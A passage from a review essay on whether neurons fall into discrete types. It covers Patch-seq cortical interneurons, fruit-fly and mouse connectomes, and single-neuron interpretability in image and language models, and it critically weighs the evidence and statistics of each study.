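Variation inside single types is better evidence. In one *Vip* type, the cells differed in rebound, the brief rise in voltage after a negative current stops. The cells with low rebound were close in gene expression to a neighbouring type whose cells tend to have low rebound. Random recording errors wouldn't produce that pattern, but assigning cells near the border between the two types to the wrong one could. Scala and colleagues say they can't fully exclude technical causes.

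They liken the cortex's types to the leaves of a banana tree, which are big and few, and not to those of an olive tree, which are small and numerous. They also say their data agree well overall with those of Gouwens and colleagues. The two groups differ more in emphasis than in their data, since one looked for types on which all the measurements agree and the other looked at what happens between types.

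Patch-seq can also establish what kind of cell a cluster contains. Another group had described a second kind of chandelier cell, but when Tasic and colleagues compared those cells with their own types by gene expression, most matched a type closely related to neurogliaform cells, which have a small, dense axon around the cell body. Scala and colleagues recovered neurogliaform shapes for this type, independent evidence that the cells had been misnamed.

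### From mouse cells to human cells

*Cross-Species Transfer Learning for Electrophysiology-to-Transcriptomics Mapping in Cortical GABAergic Interneurons* (Schwider and Ramezani, 2026) repeated the electrical part of Gouwens and colleagues' analysis on public recordings, then tried it on human neurons from surgically removed tissue. Software reduced each cell's recordings to 44 numbers describing features such as spike shape and firing pattern. A random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, then predicted the cell's gene-defined family from these numbers.

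| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | 3,699 | 506 |
| Families to choose from | 5 | 4 |
| Accuracy from always guessing the largest family | 45% | 58% |
| Accuracy of the classifier | 90.7% | 75.2% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.87 | 0.66 |

Macro-F1 scores each family on both the cells it missed and the cells wrongly assigned to it, then averages the scores, so a rare family counts as much as a common one. The mouse result reproduces the main separations between families, which confirms that the analysis works. It isn't a test on new animals, because the recordings came from the same institute's mouse project. The human accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because more than half of the human cells were *Pvalb* cells.

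Schwider and Ramezani then tested whether mouse cells could help classify human ones. They trained a neural network on both species together, then finished its training on human cells alone. Its macro-F1 was 0.680, compared with 0.658 for a basic network trained only on human cells. They call this a consistent improvement, but the gain of about 0.02 is smaller than the basic network's standard deviation of 0.029. A more elaborate network trained only on human cells reached 0.675, so very little of the gain can be attributed to the mouse data.

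The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether species share cell types. It used only the broad families, and merged a fifth mouse family, *Sncg*, into *Vip* to match the human labels. A poor result would also have been hard to interpret, because the human sample was small and the tissue came from a different source. The evidence for shared types comes more from gene expression itself. The review *Multimodal Nature of the Single-cell Primate Brain Atlas* concludes that cortical cell types are largely conserved between rodents and primates.

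### What a hierarchy with fuzzy leaves is good for

The finest types may be partly arbitrary, but Yao and colleagues defend listing all 5,322 of them because the atlas is a reference. They say it lets laboratories compare their cells, helps them build tools for targeting particular cells, and can change as better data arrive. In Hughlings Jackson's terms, they are defending a botanist's classification on a gardener's practical grounds, and much of their defence is convincing.

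A hierarchy also handles uncertainty better than a flat list. When Tasic and colleagues matched other researchers' Patch-seq cells to their types, they accepted a match only if its probability was at least 80 per cent. Otherwise they moved up the tree until they reached a branch that met the threshold. A cell with a 50 per cent chance of belonging to one type and a 35 per cent chance of belonging to its sibling would get the label of the branch that contains both, which is less specific but much more likely to be right.

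Researchers can also use genes to target chosen cells in a living animal. Tasic and colleagues used a marker gene, *Vipr2*, to breed mice in which they could target chandelier cells. *A marmoset brain cell census reveals regional specialization of cellular identities* describes a similar tool for monkeys. Short stretches of DNA that are active only in certain cell types made selected interneurons fluoresce, and the researchers then reconstructed the cells' shapes.

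Some fine distinctions in gene expression also match differences in connections and function. In the frontal area of the mouse cortex, Tasic and colleagues found three types of a large excitatory neuron that sends its axon out of the cortex. Two of the types project to the thalamus and the third to the medulla, in the brainstem. A companion study found that the thalamus-projecting cells help plan movements and the medulla-projecting cells help carry them out. These differences are stronger evidence for separating the two groups than any clustering score.

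But cells that a tool labels reliably may still not form a separate type. Two laboratories whose marker genes pick out different parts of one gradient could get different results and wrongly think they disagree about the same cells. For cells in the middle of a gradient, reporting their position along it as well as the nearest type would be more informative. Scala and colleagues want future studies to also map the cells' connections, which electron microscopy can trace synapse by synapse.

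## Cell types defined by wiring diagrams

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a piece of nervous system and the synapses between them. It should be a good basis for defining cell types because it shows each cell's shape and connections, and it includes quiet cells that an electrode would miss. Researchers can also compare connectomes from several fruit flies. In the first large comparison, they could find a close match in a second fly for nearly every neuron in the first, yet they couldn't find about a third of the first fly's proposed types there.

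### From images to types

Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, mapped the whole nervous system of a male fruit fly. Seven electron microscopes ran for 13 months and produced an image of 160 trillion voxels (three-dimensional pixels), each 8 nanometres wide. Software aligned the images, traced the neurons and marked the synapses. About 82 per cent of the synaptic sites it marked were real, and it found about 81 per cent of all the real ones. People then spent an estimated 44 person-years correcting the tracing, joining fragments of the same neuron and separating neurons that the software had fused. Only 40 per cent of the detected connections have a corrected neuron on both sides.

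To sort neurons into types, researchers need a measure of how alike two neurons are. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* (Schlegel, Yin and colleagues, 2024) uses two measures, the first of which compares shapes. Software aligns the brains, turns each neuron into a cloud of points, and records the branch's direction at each point. It pairs every point in one neuron with the nearest point in the other, then scores the pairs on how close they are and how well their directions agree. This works when neurons of the same type occupy the same place, but not when they sit side by side like tiles.

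The second measure compares connections. Each neuron gets a list of its synapse counts with every type of partner, and the similarity of two lists *a* and *b* is

$$\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

If there are three types of partner, a neuron with synapse counts of (20, 10, 0) has a similarity of 1 to one with (40, 20, 0), and of only 0.2 to one with (0, 10, 20). Doubling every count doesn't change the similarity, which helps when the software finds more synapses in one brain than in the other. But comparing the counts requires the partner types to have the same names in both brains, so Schlegel and colleagues first matched the obvious cases by shape, then used those labels to compare the connections of the rest.

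### The types that didn't reappear

The earlier of the two maps, the hemibrain, covers about half of a female fly's brain. Researchers sorted its neurons into 5,235 types by shape, about 90 per cent of which were new. These types were based on one side of one animal's brain. The later map, FlyWire, covers the whole brain of another female and contains 139,255 neurons.

Schlegel and colleagues treated each hemibrain type as a prediction. If the type was real, they should find a distinct group of cells with the same properties on both sides of the FlyWire brain.

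| Result in FlyWire | Hemibrain types | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Matched one to one | 2,920 | 56% |
| Matched after merging or splitting | 664 | 13% |
| Not re-identified | 1,651 | 32% |

Individual neurons matched much better. Schlegel and colleagues checked a sample by eye and estimated that 99 per cent of hemibrain neurons have a counterpart of very similar shape in FlyWire. The hemibrain team had also divided some shape-based types into 640 finer types that differed only in their connections. Schlegel and colleagues re-identified just 14 per cent of these, partly because they found the finer types so hard to reproduce that they usually stopped at the shape-based type.

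A neuron can have a good match while its type has none if the types form what Schlegel and colleagues call a "daisy-chain". Suppose type A resembles B, B resembles C and C resembles D. A neuron from the second brain that falls between B and C has close lookalikes in the first, but nobody can say which label it should get. Merging all four types would remove the ambiguity but would also combine A and D, which are clearly different. Schlegel and colleagues mostly left such chains unresolved until more brains were available, so the 32 per cent includes some types that less cautious researchers would have merged.

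The original types had several problems. Many neurons extend past the edge of the hemibrain, and in some cases the missing part distinguished two types. Complete neurons were easier to match, but Schlegel and colleagues don't think missing parts are the main explanation.

Over-splitting was a more general problem. The hemibrain team had deliberately split types when in doubt, because it expected that merging them later would be easy. Merging was enough to correct 7 per cent of the types, but many others needed to exchange members. For example, four neurons might have every combination of a long or short branch and strong or weak input from the eyes. Suppose the first team splits them by branch length, but a second brain shows that only the difference in input is consistent between animals. Each correct type then contains one neuron from each of the old types, so merging the old types can't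 recover the correct ones.

With only one brain, it is very hard to tell individual quirks from real differences between types. About one in six types has a different number of cells on the left and right of the FlyWire brain, and one in three has a different number in the two flies. A few neurons also take the wrong route. In one hemisphere of the FlyWire brain, a large bundle of visual axons passes a structure on the wrong side but still reaches its targets.

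Connections vary more than shapes do. If two types share a single synapse in the hemibrain, the chance of finding any connection between them on a given side of FlyWire is 42 per cent. For connections of more than ten synapses, it is above 90 per cent. Some of the variation comes from the mapping. For example, the interiors of certain neurons look almost black in the images, and the software misses synapses there. Schlegel and colleagues simulated such errors and concluded that a difference of up to 30 per cent in a connection's strength may not be biological. A type that depends on a few weak connections could easily be an artefact of one animal or one map.

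The 2023 preprint *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* reported that many hemibrain types "could not yet be re-identified". A year later, Schlegel and colleagues concluded that most of the types still unmatched would never reappear in their original form. When they clustered the unmatched neurons from both brains by their connections, neurons of one proposed type often fell into different clusters, mixed with neurons from other types. This is good evidence for their conclusion, although they concede that it is hard to prove a type doesn't exist.

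### Defining a type with more than one brain

Schlegel and colleagues proposed a new definition of a cell type as a group of neurons in which each resembles a matching group in another brain more closely than it resembles any other neuron in its own brain. For types with several cells per brain, "any other neuron" has to mean any neuron outside the group.

Suppose the first brain has neurons A, B and C, the second has neurons 1, 2 and 3, and someone has proposed that A, B and C are three types. The similarity scores run from 0 to 1:

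| Proposed type | Best match outside the type, same brain | Match in the second brain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, 0.40 | 1, 0.80 | passes |
| B | C, 0.85 | 3, 0.80 | fails |
| C | B, 0.85 | 2, 0.79 | fails |
| B and C merged | A, 0.40 | 2 and 3, at least 0.77 | passes |

A is a type because its counterpart in the other brain resembles it far more than its neighbours do. B and C are not separate types because they are more alike than either is to anything in the second brain, so the difference between them is smaller than the ordinary difference between animals. A small difference can still separate two types if it is repeatable. If B had matched neuron 2 with a score of 0.90, and C had matched neuron 3 equally well, B and C would have counted as separate types, even though they would be just as alike as before.

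Software arranges the neurons from three hemispheres (the hemibrain and the two sides of FlyWire) in a tree, with similar neurons on neighbouring branches. It then finds the smallest branches that contain neurons from all three hemispheres in roughly equal numbers, and people review the results. This can reveal types that the original team missed. One hemibrain type, AOTU063, has six similar-looking neurons in each hemisphere. Their connections divide them into two groups, each with the same number of neurons from every hemisphere, so Schlegel and colleagues argue that the type should be split in two.

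They also re-sorted 897 neurons from part of the fly's navigation centre without using the old labels. The hemibrain had 146 types there, and the new procedure produced 114. Of these, 44 per cent matched an old type exactly, 23 per cent were splits or merges, and the remaining third mixed members of several old types.

The rule tests whether a group reappears, but not whether a gap separates it from its neighbours. If ten neurons were evenly spaced along a continuum, at nearly the same positions in every fly, each would be closest to its counterparts in other flies and would count as a type. That may be reasonable for flies, since 59 per cent of the cross-matched types have only one neuron per hemisphere, which researchers can recognise across animals. But "type" then means something different from a cluster with empty space around it.

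Some groups will also pass by chance. If neurons were scattered at random along a continuum and two hemispheres were compared, a neuron's nearest neighbour would come from the other hemisphere about half the time. With three hemispheres, its two nearest neighbours would come one from each of the other hemispheres about 22 per cent of the time (2/3 × 1/3). This is a good reason to follow Schlegel and colleagues' advice to use at least three. Running the same procedure on a null model of scattered neurons would show how many false types to expect.

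Requiring equal numbers can cause the opposite error. A strict version of the rule would reject one well-established type of neuron in the fly's memory centre, because it is almost twice as numerous in FlyWire as in the hemibrain. The two flies may differ because they ate differently as larvae.

FlyWire's full list has 8,453 types, but they were not all tested in the same way. The comparison with the hemibrain produced 3,643 of them. Most of the others are new types from regions that the hemibrain doesn't cover, and many of these are based on comparing the left and right sides of one brain. The two sides share genes and a history, so they can share quirks. The overabundant memory neurons, for instance, are about equally numerous on both sides. For a sample of regions that the hemibrain did cover, Schlegel and colleagues checked whether types from two hemispheres still held when they added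 the third. About 70 per cent did, including types that needed a simple merge or split.

### The male fly as a further test

The male connectome covers another animal's nerve cord as well as its brain. It has 166,691 neurons, which Berg and colleagues sorted into 11,691 types. They matched 97.5 per cent of the neurons to a type in at least one earlier map.

They also report that the definitions are converging. They revised the types of about 4 per cent of FlyWire's neurons, whereas the earlier comparison had revised over 44 per cent of the hemibrain's types. But the first figure is a share of neurons and the second is a share of types. Suppose a brain has ten types with 90 neurons each and 100 types with one neuron each. Revising 40 of the single-neuron types would affect 4 per cent of the neurons but 36 per cent of the types. The fly brain is similarly lopsided, because over half of its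 neurons belong to the visual system, where types can have hundreds of members. The comparison also isn't fully independent, since Schlegel and others worked on both projects and used the existing types as a guide. The types are probably more stable than before, though not by the factor of eleven that the two percentages suggest.

A neuron without a match can also be a discovery. Berg and colleagues found 262 types only in the male and 69 only in the female. Two genes, *fruitless* and *doublesex*, control much of the difference between male and female fly brains, so neurons that really are specific to one sex should tend to express them. In the central brain, 89 per cent of the male-specific neurons had labels for one or both genes, compared with 6.4 per cent of the neurons that look the same in both sexes. This strongly supports the classification, but the gene labels, like the types, depend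 partly on shape. Electron microscope images don't show gene expression, so the researchers assigned the labels by aligning the connectome with light-microscope images of cells that express the genes.

Cell counts also support Berg and colleagues' classification of some neurons as sex-specific. One family of neurons descended from the same stem cell has 349 members in the male and 205 in the female. Without the neurons classed as sex-specific, the counts are 199 and 201. The remaining counts would probably differ more if the researchers had merely failed to recognise some shared neurons in one of the brains.

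### A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex

A whole mouse brain is still too large to map this way. In April 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a connectome of roughly one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing the cell bodies of more than 54,000 neurons. The researchers had first recorded the responses of many of these neurons to films, so they could compare wiring with function. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* calls the map a first draft of an experiment that Francis Crick had described as impossible almost 50 years earlier. An earlier attempt had traced the connections among 29 neurons with known responses.

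The tissue came from one animal, so nobody can yet apply the cross-brain rule to it. Any types that researchers define from this map will be untested against a second brain, as the hemibrain's types were before FlyWire.

Schneider-Mizell, Bodor and colleagues (2024), in *Cell-type-specific inhibitory circuitry from a connectomic census of mouse visual cortex*, asked whether inhibitory neurons form groups by what they target. They corrected the tracing of 1,352 neurons in a narrow column through all the cortical layers and mapped over 70,000 synapses from inhibitory to excitatory cells. They sorted the inhibitory neurons into four classes: those that mainly contact the area around a target's cell body, those that contact its more distant branches, those that rarely make more than one synapse on the same target, and those that mostly inhibit other inhibitory neurons.

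The classes roughly match the families defined by gene expression. They aren't evidence of gaps between them, though, because the researchers drew the borders with a classifier trained on cells that experts had labelled. Within the first class, the preference for the cell body over the nearby branches varied continuously.

There is better evidence for a division within the fourth class. Of its 29 neurons, 21 mainly inhibited cells of the second class, as earlier work on such neurons had suggested. The other eight mainly inhibited cells of the first class, which was a new finding. Their synapses on those cells were also 69 per cent larger than their synapses on other inhibitory cells. Synapse size was not used to sort the neurons, so it is independent evidence for the division. But eight cells from one mouse is a very small sample, and this group is an obvious one to look for in a second animal.

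Schneider-Mizell and colleagues then grouped the inhibitory neurons by which kinds of excitatory cell they contact, instead of by which part of the cell they contact. This produced 18 "motif groups", 15 of which contained neurons from at least two of the four classes. For example, one neuron might inhibit a certain kind of layer 5 cell at its cell body while another inhibits the same kind of cell at its distant branches. These two neurons would be in the same motif group but in different classes. Schneider-Mizell and colleagues don't regard motif groups as cell types, but as a separate principle of organisation. Connections alone can therefore support two sensible classifications that group the same neurons differently.

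A neuron could also seem to prefer certain targets just because its axon grows where they are. To account for this, the researchers built a null model by repeatedly replacing each inhibitory neuron's targets with random ones that receive synapses at the same depth and on the same part of the cell. They then divided the neuron's real number of synapses onto each kind of target by the typical number in the null model. A neuron with 30 synapses onto one kind of cell, compared with 10 in the null model, scores 3. One motif group concentrated heavily on layer 2 cells but did not consistently exceed the null model, because its axons hardly left that layer. Still, 17 of the 18 groups contacted some kinds of target consistently more or less often than position would predict.

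### Whether excitatory cells have types of shape

Earlier studies had sorted excitatory cortical neurons by shape into 9 to 19 types. Weis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *An unsupervised map of excitatory neuron dendritic morphology*, tested whether such types exist in the MICrONS map. They trained a neural network to describe the branches of each of 32,571 neurons with 32 numbers, without specifying which features of a shape matter. The network received two slightly altered copies of a neuron, for instance with the cell rotated or some branches missing, and learned to give both nearly the same description.

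For comparison, the researchers made artificial data with exactly 20 clusters and varied how much the clusters overlapped. They clustered each data set many times from different random starting points. When the artificial clusters were well separated, the runs agreed best when the software was set to find the correct number of clusters, 20. When the clusters overlapped heavily, agreement fell as the number of clusters rose. The real neurons behaved like the heavily overlapping data. With 20 clusters, the agreement between runs, corrected for chance, was 0.63 for the real neurons and 0.62 for artificial data with substantial overlap.

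They also tested for a gap between each pair of neighbouring clusters. They projected the cells onto the line between the two cluster centres and measured how far the distribution departed from a single peak. From layer 2 to the upper part of layer 5, no pair was well separated. The most clearly separated type was a large layer 5 neuron with a thick tuft of branches near the brain's surface and an axon that leaves the cortex. In layer 6, upside-down cells and some cells at the very bottom of the cortex were also distinct. Measurements that earlier researchers had designed by hand showed the same overall pattern, so the continuum probably isn't an artifact of the network.

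Schneider-Mizell and colleagues found 17 types among the excitatory cells of the same cortex, but the two results conflict less than they seem to. They clustered the cells by the number, size and position of incoming synapses as well as by shape. For example, two of their layer 2 types look similar, but one receives 80 per cent more synapses than the other. Weis and colleagues agree that other features may reveal types that shape can't. However, Schneider-Mizell and colleagues used their null model to test the wiring between types, not whether there are gaps between the types.

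A more persuasive argument for some of the 17 types is that inhibitory neurons connect to them differently. In layer 5, cells that project out of the cortex and cells that project within it are neighbours, but they receive inhibition from largely separate sources. *Cadherins orchestrate specific patterns of perisomatic inhibition onto distinct pyramidal cell populations* (Jézéquel, Condomitti and colleagues, 2025) found that these two kinds of cell also express different sets of genes, which help determine the inhibitory connections they receive. The case is weaker for the two layer 2 types. One receives 60 per cent fewer inhibitory synapses than the other, but the two were separated using their total number of incoming synapses, which tends to rise and fall with the number of inhibitory ones.

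### Whether similar neurons connect

Researchers had recorded the neurons' activity before slicing the tissue, so they could test whether neurons that respond alike tend to be connected. In *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025) found that excitatory neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect, within and between layers and visual areas. Closeness did not fully explain this result, although nearby neurons have more chances to connect and may also respond alike.

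Experiments on living mice support this "like-to-like" rule. Ogando, Abdeladim and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity augments the accuracy of cortical representations*, used light to activate groups of neurons that prefer the same orientation, and found like-to-like excitation among them. Inhibition can follow a similar pattern. Znamenskiy, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Functional specificity of recurrent inhibition in visual cortex*, measured the connections of one family of inhibitory cells and found that each cell most strongly inhibited the excitatory neurons that shared its visual preferences and strongly excited it. Researchers had previously thought that these inhibitory cells inhibited their neighbours more or less indiscriminately.

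None of this requires neurons to fall into distinct functional types. Suppose neurons prefer every possible angle of a bar, and each connects mainly to neurons whose preferred angle is within 20 degrees of its own. The wiring would follow function closely, but any border between "vertical cells" and "diagonal cells" would separate neurons that connect to each other. A like-to-like rule also wouldn't confirm that simple cells drive complex cells, because that depends on the direction of the connections.

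Shape and function can also be related without types. Some layer 4 neurons in the primary visual cortex have branches that turn away from layer 5. Weis and colleagues used each neuron's responses to visual stimuli to partly predict how strongly its branches turned away. Much of the relationship came from depth, since these neurons lie in a narrow strip just above layer 5. Depth alone explained 21 per cent of the variation, and adding the responses raised this to 28 per cent.

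## Single neurons in AI models

Researchers can record every neuron in an AI model on any input and switch off any of them, which no electrode or connectome allows in a brain. Even so, opinion has reversed twice on whether single neurons are meaningful on their own. Early researchers found units that seemed to detect objects. By 2023, much of the field believed that a typical neuron responds to a mix of unrelated things. Several studies from 2026 now suggest that a short description fits most neurons, at least when they fire strongly. But the researchers differ on what counts as a neuron having one job, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

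### Object detectors and their importance

In 2012 researchers at Google trained a network on unlabelled still frames from YouTube videos and found a unit that responded strongly to cats' faces. In 2017 Bau and colleagues searched for such units systematically. They compared the parts of each image where a unit was active with hand-drawn outlines of objects, materials and textures, and called the unit a detector if the two overlapped enough. As a control, they rotated a layer's axes so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. The rotated layer carried the same information but contained far fewer detectors, so the match between units and objects depended on the choice of axes.

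A detector in this sense may not matter to the network, so it doesn't yet meet Barez and colleagues' definition of a feature, which also requires a causal effect. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues tested the link between selectivity and importance in 2018. They adapted an index from neuroscience:

$$\frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{rest}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{rest}}$$

Here μ_max is a unit's average activation for the class of image it responds to most, and μ_rest is its average for all the other classes. A unit that averages 8 for one class and 2 for the rest scores 0.6. The researchers then switched units off and measured how much the network's accuracy fell. The index predicted this drop poorly, and highly selective units were generally no more important than units without a clear preference.

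However, overall accuracy can hide a large loss in a single class. Suppose a network sorts images into 1,000 equally common classes and loses a unit that affects only one of them. If accuracy on that class falls from 80 to 40 per cent, overall accuracy falls by 0.04 percentage points. Later the same year, Zhou, Sun and colleagues confirmed the result for overall accuracy, but found that selectivity did help predict how much a unit mattered to a particular class.

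### The cat and car neuron

The best-known argument against treating single neurons as the unit of analysis came from InceptionV1, an image network from 2014. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) described a neuron in it that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* adds cats' legs to the list and gives the usual interpretation, that the neuron happened to acquire two unrelated features. *Zoom In* also traced a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog detectors, as if the network were storing the car there for later layers to retrieve. In the cortex, mixed selectivity can combine variables that an animal has to use together, but the mixing in InceptionV1 had no such obvious purpose.

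Superposition may explain why a single neuron responds to several unrelated features. Suppose a layer has four neurons and represents each feature by activating two of them. Four neurons form six possible pairs, so the layer can represent six features. Neurons 1 and 2 might represent cats' faces, while neurons 1 and 3 represent the fronts of cars. Each neuron then helps represent three unrelated features. A neuron in the next layer can still detect cats' faces by firing only when neurons 1 and 2 are both active.

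The scheme fails when features appear together. If a cat's face appears with the feature that uses neurons 3 and 4, all four neurons are active, and the next layer will detect all six features. Superposition is therefore worthwhile only if the features rarely appear together. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues trained small artificial networks that represented extra features when those features were rare but not when they were common.

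If superposition is the explanation, it is hard to learn anything from a single neuron. Many other ways of pairing features would work equally well, so which features share a neuron is mostly an accident of training.

Early attempts to label neurons in language models were also discouraging. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls two results from 2023. Anthropic researchers graded neurons in a small one-layer model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. At OpenAI, a project that Cammarata started used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL, and then predict their activations from the descriptions. By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7 per cent of the neurons were interpretable.

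*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons in AlexNet, an image network from 2012, with principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. Explanations based on the principal components were more complete and easier to understand than those based on neurons.

### A second look at InceptionV1

Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026, calling it an informal essay and a working hypothesis. The essay argues that researchers, including Cammarata, misread both famous examples from *Zoom In*.

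*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese news article about the essay, reports that in the new reading, the cat and car neuron detects V shapes. Pointed fox faces and jets of flame activate it, while round objects reduce its activation. Researchers had relied on images that software synthesised to activate a neuron as strongly as possible. InceptionV1's training pictures contain many cats and dogs, so the software tended to add whiskers and fur whether or not they helped activate the neuron. Cammarata's team made synthetic images that activate the network more as real photographs do, and also looked at what suppressed the neuron most.

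The V-shape description is better than a new name for "cats and cars" because it also covers flames. But V shapes are common in photographs, so the description also needs to specify which ones leave the neuron inactive.

The supposed dog detectors turned out to respond to things that face the camera and have two matching sides. These include cars seen from the front, and the detectors pass their signal to later circuits for both cars and dogs. Cammarata adds that no later neuron responds to the combination that was supposed to hide the car, and knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

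Cammarata attributes the remaining hard-to-interpret neurons in InceptionV1's later layers to its architecture and to weak tools. Researchers originally found almost no neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret. After improvements to the architecture, with no change in the network's size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of them were. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller networks, one neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific kinds.

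Cammarata tested superposition directly by reducing an early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. If networks pack unrelated features together when they have too few neurons, the neurons in this layer should have responded to mixtures of unrelated features. But all ten were interpretable, and they responded to broader features than the original neurons did. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

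This test is limited because superposition is supposed to work only for features that rarely occur together, and curves and circles appear in nearly every photograph. The smaller versions of the whole network are better evidence because their later layers respond to rarer things, such as kinds of car. The neurons in those layers also came to respond to a broader range of things, but not an arbitrary one.

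### How neurons acquire extra meanings

Cammarata's alternative to superposition is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect new things related to what it already detects. For example, one neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A person who saw only the first and last examples would call the neuron polysemantic.

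The explanation is plausible, but it could easily be stretched to fit almost any neuron, because some chain of associations links almost any two things. Researchers had the same problem when they widened the concept behind the Jennifer Aniston cell to include her co-star. Cammarata's observations of neurons during training provide some protection, because the order in which a neuron acquires its meanings could contradict a proposed chain. Researchers could also build a null model by mixing passages that activate different neurons and measuring how often the same method finds a sensible link between them.

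### The 90 per cent estimate

Neurons in most current language models differ slightly from the simple kind that adds up its inputs and removes negative values. Each computes two weighted sums of its inputs, *g* and *u*, and multiplies them after passing the first through a smooth gate:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g) \times u, \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(g) = \frac{g}{1+e^{-g}}$$

When *g* is very negative, the gate is closed and the activation *a* is close to zero. When *g* is 3 and *u* is −2, *a* is about −5.7. The neuron then adds *a* times a fixed vector to the residual stream. The activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata treats these two "poles" separately.

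In preliminary audits of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata and colleagues estimated that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and the researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent.

Counting poles instead of neurons makes the total look cleaner. A neuron that detects courtrooms when positive and recipes when negative counts as two poles that each detect one thing, but the older studies would probably have called it polysemantic. Some neurons use only one pole heavily, so the figure for whole neurons could be about the same or considerably lower.

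The estimate also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata says it changes with the cutoff for weak activations and whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one job. At weaker activations, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds to MAGA hats and people around him, and a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata regards these as related extras, but a stricter rater might count some of them as additional jobs.

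In other cases, the software was wrong. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's "unrelated" activations came just before the word "boat", so the neuron was probably helping to predict that word. The software missed this because it looked only at the preceding text. Cammarata says that closer inspection nearly always explains such exceptions. But checking only the exceptions can move the figure in just one direction, so researchers would also need to recheck a sample of the neurons that seemed to have one job.

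The change since 2023 is still large, but both the tools and the models have changed, so comparing 1.7 per cent with 90 per cent can't show how much each contributed. Running the new tools on GPT-2 XL would separate their effects.

### Predicting when a neuron fires

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has more formal tests, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer's neurons belong to groups called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few experts.

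They first tested whether the model needs its weak activations. For each token, they kept the strongest 7.8 per cent of the activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. This raised the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, by 2.9 per cent. If the loss had been 2.0 before the change, the model would typically have given the correct next token about 6 per cent less probability afterwards. The weak activations therefore matter, but much less than one would expect from their number.

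Tigges and colleagues determined a neuron's function from how it worked inside the model as well as from the text that activated it. They traced which earlier neurons drove each strong activation and which later ones used it, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Two very different passages can therefore belong to the same mode if the neuron does the same thing in both. Most neurons had either one mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

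They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- **Detection:** A language model used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation:** The researchers removed the neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that could be repaired.
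- **Synthesis:** Using the description, a model wrote text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Detection is the easiest of these tests, because random text seldom mentions Colorado. The same score would also be less useful in ordinary use, where a neuron may fire rarely. Suppose a neuron fires in 10 of 1,000 passages and the judge is right 95 per cent of the time, both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't. The judge will correctly flag nine or ten passages and wrongly flag about 50, so only around one in six of its flags will be correct.

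The synthesis result is more impressive, because the description has to predict the neuron's response to text that wasn't used to write the description. But synthesis tests only the top of the neuron's range. Tigges and colleagues say that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and that their descriptions are more precise for stronger activations. The descriptions are therefore least reliable for the 94 per cent of activations in between.

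### Circuits made of neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a behaviour needs far more neurons than SAE latents, as one would expect if neurons were poor units. The tests used Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and sentences in which a verb has to agree with its subject. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do".

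For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs of sentences to rank the units by their estimated effect on the verb, and 40 other pairs to test the result. They kept the top-ranked units as the circuit and replaced every other unit's activation with its average. The main score is

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{none})}{m(\text{model}) - m(\text{none})}$$

where *m* is how strongly the model prefers the correct verb, and "none" means that every unit has its average activation. If *m* is 4 for the whole model, 3.8 for the circuit and 0 for none, faithfulness is 0.95. The researchers also did the reverse and averaged out only the circuit, which should remove the preference if the circuit contains everything important.

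About 200 of the model's 458,752 MLP neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests. SAE circuits of similar size did no better, even though they could include the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because researchers used the output of the MLP layer, where every entry mixes thousands of neurons. Circuits made of those entries were about 100 times as large as circuits made of neurons. This difference resembles the one Bau and colleagues found when they rotated a layer, and is good evidence that the neurons are special directions. Arora and colleagues eliminated the rest of the SAEs' advantage with a better way of estimating each unit's effect.

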